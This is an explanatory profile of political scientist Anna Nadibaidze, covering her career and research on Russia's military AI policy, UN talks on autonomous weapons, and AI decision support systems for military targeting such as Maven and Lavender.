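# Anna Nadibaidze: her career and her research on military AI

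## Who is Anna Nadibaidze, and how did she come to study military AI?

Anna Nadibaidze is a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU) who studies how states, armed forces and companies talk about, build and govern military artificial intelligence (AI). Her doctoral work explained why Russia's leaders want AI and why Russian diplomats resist new rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Her more recent work is largely about software that helps military staff choose targets, and how much real influence people keep over those decisions once they rely on the software.

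As of 21 November 2026, when she was the guest on Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’*, a podcast episode about Russia's military AI, she was a postdoctoral researcher at the university's Center for War Studies. She also spent the autumn of 2026 as a visiting scholar at the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Canada. Her project there was a preliminary framework for assessing the risks of AI in military targeting decisions, according to the school's profile *Anna Nadibaidze*.

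### A start in European politics

Nadibaidze earned a BA in political science and history at McGill University in Montreal in 2015 and an MSc in International Relations at the London School of Economics in 2016. In 2018 she joined Open Europe, a London think tank that worked on Britain's relationship with the European Union, as a research and communications associate.

Her main surviving work from that job is a briefing, *European security cooperation after Brexit* (Nadibaidze, 2019). She argued that Britain, the EU and the other member states had largely failed to address how Brexit would affect security. She expected a no-deal exit to do most of its practical damage to policing, where Britain would lose the European Arrest Warrant and access to shared criminal databases. Defence would suffer less, since Britain cooperated mostly through NATO and bilateral intelligence ties. She also doubted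 that Britain would join EU-led missions without a say in running them, which she called a "subordinate role". Her doctorate was later about states that care a great deal about their rank, though this one remark is too little to show an early interest in the subject.

She also wrote for a wider audience. Her author page on Social Europe lists two articles, neither of them about technology. One is on EU accession talks for North Macedonia and Albania, and the other is on Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen in the European elections.

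### The debate she joined

Nadibaidze told Branka Marijan in *Q&A* (2025) that her work on military AI "really began" when she joined the AutoNorms research project in March 2021. She recalled that around that time, a UN report stated that fully autonomous weapons had been used for the first time in an armed conflict, the civil war in Libya. A handful of concepts from the debate over such weapons recur in everything she has written since.

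An autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects and attacks targets without human intervention. UN documents usually call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The technology behind them has long been in service. Ingvild Bode, the political scientist who leads AutoNorms, put the number of systems already able to track targets autonomously at more than 130. *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* (Bode 2020) gives air defence systems and loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before diving on a target) as examples. A system that can track a target can't necessarily attack it without human intervention, so the figure is not a count of AWS. A closer example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had picked its final target, according to a New York Times report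 that Meduza cites.

An AI-based decision support system (AI DSS) analyses data, ranks options or suggests targets, and an officer then approves or rejects its output. Russia's Svod, Ukraine's Delta and the American Maven are broadly systems of this kind. Unlike an autonomous weapon, an AI DSS formally leaves the decision to a person. In practice the distinction can blur, because an officer who approves every suggestion in a few seconds may contribute very little to the decision.

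This is why people argue over human control, the principle that humans must keep control over the use of force. Bode wrote in 2020 that most states found force without any human control unacceptable but had not agreed at what point control stops being "meaningful". Is a person in control if they act on a computer's recommendation without being able to follow how the computer reached it? Nadibaidze and her colleagues now often prefer the term human agency, by which they mean a person's capacity to understand a system, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act to affect its use.

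International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. People and states hold these duties and cannot transfer them to software. In her interview with Marijan, Nadibaidze asked how anyone could ensure the accountability the law requires if the humans who officially made the decision had in fact trusted the algorithm too much.

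The main forum for this is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. States have debated autonomous weapons there since 2013, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Halfway through the treaty's week-long review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban. The conference of the treaty's 128 parties still ended without a mandate to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold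 (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and are then to recommend whether the text should be binding, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

### AutoNorms and its theory of norms

The question behind AutoNorms was more or less where the working rules for such weapons come from while treaty talks move this slowly. The project ran at SDU from August 2020 to July 2025 on a grant of about €1.5 million from the European Research Council.

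The project uses "norm" to mean a shared understanding of appropriate behaviour, which can be a legal rule or something nobody has written down. A norm need not be morally right. In an interview with Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives the example of slavery, which was once a norm. Scholars of international relations have mostly studied how norms arise in public, when states argue at the UN and write texts. Bode holds that norms also grow out of practices, which she defines as patterned ways of doing things. Armed forces used landmines for decades before diplomats discussed them, and in that time people formed a sense of what was normal.

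The argument rests mainly on air defence. A military buys a system that can detect and classify incoming objects faster than any operator, then trains operators to respond to its output, which amounts to "this is a target, attack it, yes or no". Bode told Ruigrok that the operator sometimes has as little as ten seconds, hardly enough to check anything independently. After years of this routine, the operator's limited role comes to look ordinary. By the time diplomats discuss human control, a low standard already exists in practice, and no one has debated it. The team's report to the EU, CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, describes this as a norm that gives humans a reduced role in specific decisions to use force and treats the reduction as "normal".

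This argument has a gap, though. A military may do something routinely because it is cheap or fast, or because nobody has complained, without having any view on whether it is appropriate. The report does offer evidence on this point. In the UN debate, some states ignored existing systems, others argued that these systems fall outside the discussion because they have human operators, and others held them up as best practice. The last response is good evidence of a norm, since a state that recommends a practice presumably approves of it. Silence is much weaker evidence, and might reflect only military secrecy.

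Secrecy is also the project's main practical problem. Bode planned to combine a database of weapon systems with interviews, observation of meetings, analysis of images and surveys of public attitudes. But much of the work has relied on manufacturers' press releases and brochures, comparisons with similar civilian technology, and conversations with officials on the margins of UN meetings. The researchers could not watch military exercises in Russia or China. They mostly infer practices in those countries from what people there publish or choose to tell them.

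The original plan, described in CORDIS's *The role of AI in warfare*, covered the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Bode chose them because they had invested most in weaponised AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries. In each country, the team would study the military, UN diplomacy, civilian technology with military uses (such as self-driving cars) and popular culture, on the theory that films and news images of killer robots also shape what people find acceptable. The team later added France and India. Coverage was uneven, and by a closing roundtable in March 2026, announced in the EUI's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and changing international norms*, the in-depth country research consisted of China, Russia and the United States.

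Nadibaidze studied Russia, which was an odd case. Bode noted in 2020 that Russian arms makers were reportedly developing weapons with autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, while the country's diplomats questioned whether autonomous weapons existed at all.

### The doctorate and the posts since

Her PhD project, "Artificial Intelligence, Practices, and Status in International Relations", ran from March 2021 to February 2024, according to the Center for War Studies' staff page *Anna Nadibaidze*. It took a constructivist approach, which explains what states want by their identities and shared ideas as well as their power and material interests. A biography from those years, GCSP's *Ms Anna Nadibaidze*, describes the subject as the relationship between the development of AI and Russian state identity. She received the degree in 2024.

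She stayed at SDU as a researcher on AutoNorms and its follow-on, AutoPractices, in which the team set out to turn its findings into practical guidance for strengthening human agency. In 2024–25 she was also a visiting fellow at the university's Danish Institute for Advanced Study, according to SDU's fellowship profile *Anna Nadibaidze*.

She now works on HuMach, another project led by Bode, funded by the Independent Research Fund Denmark. It is about "distributed agency", as when an officer and a piece of software produce a targeting decision together. The researchers want to know how much room the officer still has to deliberate. The Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) gives August 2024 as the project's start, but Nadibaidze's part runs from August 2025 to July 2028.

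### Who she works with

Bode developed the theory of norms before Nadibaidze arrived. The two have often written together, on autonomous drones, on the war in Ukraine and in most of the larger team papers. Nadibaidze's contribution can differ considerably from one publication to the next, so it helps to know who did what.

She has mostly written alone about Russia. The AutoNorms publication list, also part of CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, lists three journal articles on Russia by her alone, from 2022 and 2024. She wrote her comparisons between countries with others. Her co-authors on a 2023 article comparing Chinese, Russian and American practices were Bode; Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts, who both work on the United States; and Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who works on China. Huelss and Watts were also her co-authors on a study of how people in France, India, Japan and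 the United States tell stories about weaponised AI. She and Nicolò Miotto compared Russian and American discourse on AI and nuclear stability.

The decision-support research is much more collaborative. Qiaochu Zhang, the team's other China specialist, wrote the 2024 review of these systems with Nadibaidze and Bode, and Zhang and Watts worked with them on a 2025 article about human agency across a system's lifecycle. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute collaborated on AutoPractices. He is also the third author, with Bode and Nadibaidze, of a paper on control and human agency that Bode presented at Utrecht University (HuMach, 2025).

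Nadibaidze has worked with Robin Vanderborght of the University of Antwerp, who is outside the Danish group, on how companies sell military AI. They have published an article on virtual product demonstrations as a kind of spectacle. They also wrote a commentary, listed on Opinio Juris' author page *Anna Nadibaidze*, about a TED talk by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril.

### A Russia scholar who turned to AI?

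By her own account, Nadibaidze began working on military AI when she started her doctorate, which was about Russia, so she took up both subjects in the same month. The dates of her publications can give the impression that she studied Russia first, since her first journal article on Russia came out in 2022 and the review of decision support systems in 2024. But in a 2019 author note, she listed her areas of expertise as European foreign policy and security, Central and Eastern Europe, and the Western Balkans, and named neither Russia nor AI. A short author note is thin evidence of what somebody knows, and a specialist on Eastern Europe can hardly ignore Russia.

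Her emphasis later changed. She told Marijan that she and many other researchers had become more interested in how people intend to work with AI than in how "killer robots" might replace them, partly because the wider debate was moving that way. The war in Ukraine had also made more information available. Her subjects moved beyond the Kremlin too, and by 2025 she was writing about American defence startups.

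She still studies Russia. Her article on whether the country can achieve "technological sovereignty" in military AI appeared in the *Russian Analytical Digest* on 16 October 2026, and Meduza sought her views on Russia a month later.

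## What did she find about Russia and military AI?

Nadibaidze mainly argues that Russia's leaders pursue military AI, and resist rules on autonomous weapons, partly because they see Russia as a great power and want others to treat it as one. She doesn't deny that they also want better weapons. She also found that, at least until early 2023, officials announced much more than the armed forces could field.

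### Plans and capabilities

Her first long work on the subject was *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia. She used open sources such as speeches, press releases, news reports and Russian military journals.

The report begins by defining three terms that she says people often confuse, in Russia and elsewhere. An automated system follows a prewritten script, so its behaviour is fairly predictable. An autonomous system performs a task without such detailed rules, which makes it harder to predict. AI is a computer's ability to do things that people associate with intelligent beings, and engineers can use it to make a weapon more automated or more autonomous. These definitions come from English-language reference works and scholarship. Russian military writers use looser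 terms, including "automation", "robotization" and "intellectualization", the last of which is closest to AI in the modern sense.

The Russian defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon covers unmanned equipment that works by remote control, autonomously or both, unless it is a munition. Read literally, this includes a drone that a human pilots remotely but excludes a loitering munition that finds its own target. At the UN, Russian delegates wanted to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems, which they said did not exist yet.

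Nadibaidze documented more modest progress than Russia's plans and announcements suggested. In 2014 the defence ministry set a goal of robotising 30% of Russia's combat power by 2025, and in May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight on their own. But most of the uncrewed vehicles were still in development, and human operators remotely controlled those in service. The Uran-9, a robotic tank, had failed notably in Syria. The Marker, a ground vehicle, had patrolled a cosmodrome by itself in an experiment, but patrolling is much easier than fighting.

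Russia also lacked money, specialists and chips. The government planned to invest about $70 million in the AI sector up to 2024, and Russian industry relied heavily on foreign semiconductors. Its strength was in robotics, particularly military robotics. Russia held around 2% of the world's robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, but 17% of military robotics patents.

Russia's leaders wanted military AI partly for practical reasons. The country has a very long border to patrol, a shrinking pool of military personnel and a much smaller defence budget than the United States. But Putin also called AI leadership a question of Russia's "place" in the world, and officials presented the technology as a successor to nuclear weapons and space flight.

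Shoigu's announcement also contradicted what Russian diplomats were telling the UN, a mismatch similar to one Bode had noted in 2020. Nadibaidze took the mismatch as a sign that the debate inside Russia was still open. It could equally mean that officials say whatever suits their audience. That would be a problem for her next study, which relies on what Russian diplomats said at the UN.

### Why would a country that is behind oppose limits?

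She published that study in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2022. She gathered Russia's written papers and audio recordings of its delegates at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022. Using an interpretive method, she looked for recurring ideas rather than counting words or searching for terms like "multipolarity". She then asked how those ideas fitted with Russian leaders' wider view of their country.

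Nadibaidze thinks the usual explanation for Russia's stance, that it wants to be free to compete with the United States and China, is incomplete. If states decided whether to support arms control based on whether they expected to win the race, Russia should want at least some limits. Its leaders think they are behind in military AI, and limits would presumably set the front-runners back most, because they have the most to give up. But Russia opposed a treaty, a political declaration and even a voluntary code of conduct.

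Her answer is Russia's great-power identity, which she breaks into two beliefs. The first is that the world is, and should be, multipolar, with several centres of power that each run their own affairs. The second is that Russia must take part in world decisions as an equal. Russian officials often describe this as the equality of all states, but she reads it as a demand for equality with the other great powers, above all the United States.

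She traces these beliefs through three themes:

- **Global rules.** A Russian working paper of 2018 said that a definition should not sort weapons into "bad" and "good" ones to suit a particular group of states. Russia had made a similar complaint about the treaty banning cluster munitions, which it thought others had written to protect their own technical advantages.
- **Human control.** Russia agreed that people must keep control over weapons, but held that its "specific forms and methods" should be "left to the discretion of States". It called attempts to define "meaningful" control subjective and open to political misuse.
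- **Technology.** In 2021 Russia urged the expert group to avoid "hasty decisions that could hinder technological progress". Nadibaidze interprets this as a refusal to let others fix an attitude to technology that Russia doesn't share.

The technology theme seems the weakest of these as evidence of identity, because almost any state with an arms industry might say the same, and she acknowledges that the United States, Japan, China and Israel did. The statements on human control are stronger evidence, because Russia accepted the principle but objected to anyone else defining it.

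The argument also explains Russia's attachment to the CCW and its consensus rule. Nadibaidze compares the rule to Russia's veto in the UN Security Council, since both are useful and also confirm that nothing important happens without Russia.

### Does the identity argument hold up?

Russia's opposition to limits may make sense even though it was behind in military AI. A country that is behind can still oppose limits if it hopes to catch up. Limits also help it only if its rivals obey them, and it is hard for outsiders to check what a drone's software can do. By Nadibaidze's own account, Russia was also relatively good at automated and remotely controlled weapons, so it had something to lose from rules that might cover them.

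She is aware of the first of these points and says her account complements explanations based on interests. In her view, identity helps explain why Russian leaders see their interests as they do. That is reasonable, but if ordinary self-interest can explain Russia's opposition, the opposition by itself is not much evidence that identity matters.

The United States, India and Israel also thought new rules premature, though they don't share Russia's grievances about recognition. Nadibaidze replies that many of the sceptical states would accept something softer. Russia, by contrast, refused the clear commitment to human control that France and Germany proposed, the guide to good practice that the United States and four allies worked on, and the code of conduct that Washington favoured.

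This is her best reply, since it identifies something only Russia was doing. But her examples don't include India or Israel. A later article she co-wrote, *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), also makes the contrast less clear by describing Russia as one of the few states still opposed to any potential measures, "along with, among others, India, Israel, and the US".

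Her other reply is that she never claimed linear causation, only that identity made Russia's position thinkable and politically possible. This is a common stance among interpretive scholars, but it makes the argument hard to test. Russia has signed nuclear arms control treaties with the United States, and scholars she cites explain its policy in that field by the same wish for equal status. If that wish can lead Russia to accept limits in one field and reject them in another, something else must determine which it does. Perhaps it is whether the limits come as a deal between great powers or as a humanitarian campaign by smaller ones.

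The article relies on official statements, which are good evidence of Russia's position and how diplomats justified it, but much poorer evidence of why leaders adopted it. A government that simply wanted to protect its arms makers would probably also talk about sovereignty and fairness, because those reasons sound better. The article has no internal documents or interviews with decision-makers that could show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

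### What China adds

Bode and colleagues, including Nadibaidze as corresponding author, compared what China, Russia and the United States each said at the UN and what each was building. They found that all three were sceptical of binding rules, though in different ways.

The Americans asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase they deliberately kept flexible, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. China said it supported a ban, but its 2018 definition was so narrow that it seems unlikely to cover any weapon an army would want. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, wholly free of human control, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what its makers expected.

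China is a test case for Nadibaidze's puzzle, although the article doesn't use it as one. Many Chinese analysts saw the United States as the front-runner, and the article suggests that a ban appealed to Beijing partly as a way to restrain adversaries. Her reasoning predicts this behavior from a state that is behind, so China's case supports her view that Russia's conduct needs explaining. But it is a problem for her explanation, because China also wants a multipolar world and recognition as a great power, and those beliefs did not lead it to reject a treaty outright. One possible reply is that China gave up almost nothing by supporting a ban, since its definition would forbid so little. But Russia could have supported the same narrow ban, and it didn't.

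### The story Russia's leaders tell about AI

In her next article, published in the *Journal of International Relations and Development* in 2024, Nadibaidze turned from diplomacy to speeches and images for a wider public. Its main evidence is a public dataset, *The Russian Leadership's Artificial Intelligence Narrative* (2023), which lists official statements and developments from 2018 to 2023. She built it by searching for "artificial intelligence" on the websites of the president, the government and the news agencies Interfax, RIA Novosti and TASS, then choosing by hand the results that concerned the political and military leadership. She looked at photographs and videos as well as text.

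In the official story, as she reconstructs it, the state is the hero. It guides Russia towards leadership in AI despite obstacles, and in doing so shows that Russia can compete, modernise and achieve "technological sovereignty", meaning independence from foreign technology. Russia's capabilities did not match this story, and the mismatch became more obvious after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

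Nadibaidze uses the idea of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, to explain why Russian leaders keep telling this story about AI. They can never be certain that others accept their country as a great power. She argues that the story helps them hold on to that self-image when events threaten it, whether or not the technology arrives.

A simpler explanation is that boasting about AI might reassure voters, sell weapons abroad or win a ministry a larger budget. Some officials also admitted that Russia was behind. In 2019 its Security Council acknowledged that the country lagged in robotics and AI, and a deputy prime minister said it was 100 years behind the leading economies. These admissions are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders fully believed their own story, but they fit her narrower claim, since a hero needs obstacles to overcome. Her sources document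 the story well but can't really show what it did for the people who told it.

### AI and nuclear stability

In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023), Nadibaidze and Miotto applied a similar approach to nuclear weapons. They use "strategic stability" to mean roughly a situation in which nuclear powers have no incentive to fight each other. Earlier research had tried to work out AI's effect on strategic stability from the technology's characteristics. Nadibaidze and Miotto instead compared how American and Russian officials talk about AI. They make the constructivist argument that the effect depends on what states take the technology to mean.

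If Russian leaders came to believe that American AI could find their hidden missile launchers, they might put their forces on higher alert, even if the belief were false. Memory of a past false alarm can instead encourage caution. In her 2022 report, Nadibaidze linked Russian distrust of machines in grave decisions to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of attack to be false.

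*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) gives a more material account, arguing that the outcome will fundamentally depend on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident states are in that ability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

The two accounts are similar because confidence is a perception, but they differ over what causes it. Studying official language will add a lot if leaders with secure arsenals still feel threatened, but little if confidence depends mostly on the facts about submarines and launchers.

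### Has Russia changed its position at the UN?

In 2022 Nadibaidze expected Russia's position to remain difficult to change. She also thought Russia was unlikely to join talks in which it could not block proposals. Both expectations have held up well.

At the expert group's meeting in March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion began, the Russian delegation complained that EU restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position". It opposed holding most of the session formally and said it would block any substantive discussion. Procedural delays continued in July. In March 2023 Russia gave the group its armed forces' concept for developing and using AI weapons, which fits its view that each state should set its own standards.

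Russia has no veto in the UN General Assembly, where it voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4, and another in December 2024, which passed by 166 to 3. Neither created binding rules, but the 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York, outside the CCW. That is a threat in itself for Russia, since SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) found that new processes were gaining ground even though the CCW remained the main forum.

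In November 2026, Russia accepted a promise of "an instrument", which goes a little further than the "possible measures" that states had agreed to consider in 2021. But the promise keeps the consensus rule, so Russia still has a veto.

However, a correct forecast only weakly supports the identity argument, because an explanation based on military advantage would lead to the same forecast. The contrast with Washington has also faded. The United States joined Russia in voting against the Assembly's next resolution in November 2025, and a year later it too opposed legal rules in Geneva. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* connects the American attitude to a "warrior ethos" under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

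Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that great powers in general avoid restrictions, and that their main concerns include innovation, military advantage and preserving their great-power status. This suggests that Nadibaidze was right to take status seriously, but that it may explain less about Russia in particular than she thought in 2022.

She proposed that campaigners talk less about humanity and more about global security, which she thought Russian officials would find easier to accept. Russia's response to that change would be better evidence of whether she is right. Her view would be strongly supported if Russia agreed to limits presented as a bargain among major powers after rejecting similar limits that were justified on humanitarian grounds.

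### Russian military AI since the invasion

Nadibaidze's account of Russian capability has held up less well than her forecast about diplomacy. In an early 2023 article for RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, she described the invasion as "low-tech" and found little AI in Russia's drones. The KUB, a loitering munition that some reports had called a killer robot, apparently steered itself to a target a person had already chosen. Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed did not seem to recognise targets at all. The Lancet was harder to assess because outsiders could not check its makers' claim that it could find and destroy a target independently.

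She was similarly sceptical of claims that AI made Russian strikes precise. Shoigu said in April 2022 that "AI elements" had improved the targeting of Kalibr missiles. That July, Kalibr missiles killed more than 20 civilians in Vinnytsia. She expected the gap between official claims and reality to widen as sanctions took effect and specialists left Russia.

That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but the war kept changing the technology. By May 2024, Russian researchers and arms makers were concentrating on AI for drones, along with data analysis to help commanders make decisions, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) note that Russia has made AI a priority of its state arms programme for 2027 to 2033.

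Sokolov makes the largest correction in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Russia still lags years behind the West in developing its own AI, and Putin announced a new "AI headquarters" in November 2025 to speed up the work. Supposedly sovereign Russian hardware, such as the Delta Sprut XL computer, runs on smuggled chips. Yet Russia is learning to put crude automated targeting into weapons on an industrial scale. The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026 is a grim example of the possible consequences.

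Nadibaidze was therefore right that Russia depended on foreign hardware, a weakness she had identified before the invasion, and that its talk of AI leadership was hollow. But she was too quick to expect these weaknesses to keep AI off the battlefield. A cheap drone needs only a chip and software good enough to follow a vehicle for the last stretch of its flight, not a world-class model. The puzzle she began with in 2022 is also easier to explain now, because Russia uses such weapons in large numbers and has an obvious reason to oppose limits on them.

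## What does she say about AI that helps choose targets?

Nadibaidze accepts that decision support systems have uses. She worries most that speed, pressure and too much trust in a computer's output can turn human approval into a formality. She also thinks the companies selling the software make war look much tidier than it is.

### Why look beyond "killer robots"?

The debate about autonomous weapons focuses on the last step of targeting, when a weapon finds and hits a target. Most of the work comes earlier, and Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting. Software that shapes what those staff see might therefore influence more attacks than autonomous weapons do, even if an officer approves every attack.

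The influence can also be indirect. A program that schedules the transport of troops and weapons affects which attacks are possible, even though it doesn't pick targets. Nadibaidze told Marijan that this makes the exact role of such systems hard to track. When she and her colleagues wrote their review, the UN's regulatory talks covered only weapon systems. She and Bode had already written about human-machine interaction and "responsible AI" in an April 2024 post for the law blog Opinio Juris.

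### The 2024 review

The review describes what outsiders knew about these systems in September 2024. Nadibaidze and her co-authors read scholarship, policy papers and press reports, and drew on discussions at events such as the UN expert group's meetings. They concentrated on systems that learn from data rather than older software that follows fixed rules. Such a system may describe a situation, predict what will happen, recommend what to do, or do all three.

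The review's three main cases are the American Project Maven, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. It also has short entries on China, France, Britain and NATO.

The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to process its drone video, which amounted to more than 4 million hours by 2019. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. By 2024 Maven combined drone and satellite images with other sensor data on one screen, where yellow boxes marked potential targets and blue boxes marked places not to strike. An American official said the military had used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people had double-checked its suggestions.

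The evidence on Ukraine is thinner. Palantir, an American software company, supplies Ukraine with a tool that combines satellite, heat-sensor and drone data. Its chief executive, Alexander Karp, claimed that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Ukrainian volunteers built Kropyva, an app that sends a target's coordinates to the nearest artillery battery. Reportedly 90 to 95% of Ukrainian gunners use it, but Nadibaidze and her co-authors could not tell whether software of this kind contains any AI. They found even less about Russia's systems.

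Most of their detail is about Israel. According to press investigations, the Gospel system marked buildings in Gaza, and Lavender scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A third system, Where's Daddy, tracked whether people on the target list had gone home. By Israel's figures, its forces attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war.

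Nadibaidze and her co-authors take the claimed benefits seriously. Software can go through material that would take analysts weeks or months, and an army that decides faster than its enemy may gain an advantage. Better information could also spare civilians, for instance by helping armies warn them to leave or estimate the damage from hitting a power plant. Ukraine uses Palantir software to plan mine clearance. But the researchers point out that calling the software "support" implies that it helps, which isn't always true. Their recommendations are mostly about people and include more training, more time to check outputs, regular testing, and limits on the speed of targeting in populated areas.

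### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose a system is used to find members of an armed group in a large city. It searches phone records, movements and contacts for patterns like those of known members, though there may be very few known members to learn from. It gives one man a high score because he travels a lot and often calls people under suspicion. An analyst sees his name, score and location but can't follow how the software arrived at them.

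Suspicious phone records may have an innocent explanation. Skynet, an American program that analysed phone data in Pakistan, gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and wrongly identified him as a member of al-Qaeda. He travelled to meet contacts for his work as a journalist, so his phone records resembled a courier's.

With an hour and some other intelligence, the analyst might catch a mistake like that. But there may be dozens more names waiting and superiors who want results. Under that pressure, the analyst may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output without assessing it critically, even when one knows the system makes mistakes. Nadibaidze and colleagues think this bias is especially likely when the output matches what the person already believes.

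The review gives figures for how little time people have to check each target. +972 Magazine reported that Israeli staff stopped checking Lavender's list thoroughly after a sample suggested it was 90% accurate, and then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was male. One press report cited in the review put the list at 37,000 people, which would include about 3,700 mistakes at that accuracy. An American targeting expert said that Maven let him sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which is 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. In Ukraine, one account put the time between identifying a target and attacking it at two to five seconds.

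Nadibaidze and her colleagues worry that if the strike kills an innocent man, it will be hard to say who had enough knowledge and time to deserve the blame. The analyst approved it but had 20 seconds to decide. The commander set the pace but may never have seen the man's name, and the developers did not choose him as a target. Lawyers also disagree about how much a commander must understand about how a system nominates targets.

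### How good is the evidence?

The 20-second figure comes from unnamed Israeli sources. Israel's military replied that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts cross-reference intelligence and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nadibaidze and her colleagues could not verify either account, so they present the reports as signs of a trend. They are less careful in their summary table, where they list Lavender's suggestions as "double-checked by humans", a claim the press investigation disputed.

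Speed by itself is also weak evidence of automation bias. An officer might approve targets faster because the software has put all the evidence in one place. To show bias, researchers would need to know how often staff accept wrong recommendations and whether they would catch those errors without the software. The review has no such data from a war.

People can also trust a machine too little. One American targeting official said he would not fully trust Maven, because that would introduce errors. He had good reason, since analysts at a US Army corps trying out the system could identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so 60% of the time, and 30% on a cloudy or snowy day. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim by the director of the agency that helps run Maven that its models match or exceed human performance.

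Nadibaidze also rejects the idea that technology is an outside force that changes armies by itself. In Gaza, the rules mattered at least as much as the software. Israel had reportedly reserved the "human target" category for senior military leaders, then extended it to every suspected operative after October 2023 and accepted many more civilian deaths per strike. An entirely human staff working under those rules would also have killed many civilians, although the software supplied targets much faster.

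This is probably the most persuasive part of her account, because it explains why the same program might be fairly harmless in one army and deadly in another. It also explains why better software or training can achieve only a limited amount, since an analyst who checks every name properly will still approve a strike that the rules allow.

### Maven in 2026

Maven has since grown from an experiment into everyday military software. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps is also widening access under an expanded Palantir licence that took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps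 moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

Many of those users presumably never work on targeting. But the growth supports Nadibaidze's decision to look beyond weapons, since so many staff now get their picture of the war from one program.

There is still little sign of the promised precision. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made American targeting more accurate. Shabibi's version of the investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), covers early uses of military AI in Somalia. Civilian deaths rose after Maven was introduced, but that doesn't show Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes or the rules for them might have changed too. The rise does make it harder for advocates to claim that the software has made war safer for civilians.

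A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, brought wider attention to AI targeting in March 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's opinion isn't evidence that AI chose the school.

### How companies sell the software

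In a 2025 journal article, Nadibaidze and Robin Vanderborght studied the videos that defence companies make to advertise these systems. Software gives companies little to show physically, so they mix real footage with animation. Nadibaidze and Vanderborght call these videos "virtual military demonstrations". They argue that companies use them to sell a product and, by putting engineers and former officers on screen, to present themselves as authorities on what future wars will be like and how to win them.

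They chose two American companies, Palantir and Anduril, and asked what each video demonstrates, who appears in it, and how it portrays people, machines, the battlefield and the enemy. They looked for themes and did not count images. They then compared their findings with the companies' other videos and with their leaders' interviews and opinion pieces.

Palantir's TITAN is a truck that collects data from space, the air and the ground and helps soldiers find targets. The US Army awarded Palantir about $178 million for prototypes in March 2024. In the main video, an engineer describes the system over pictures of desert, forest and tundra with nobody in them. The one urban scene shows ruined buildings and no people. A cursor then moves through neat menus and maps, where targets appear as symbols to click.

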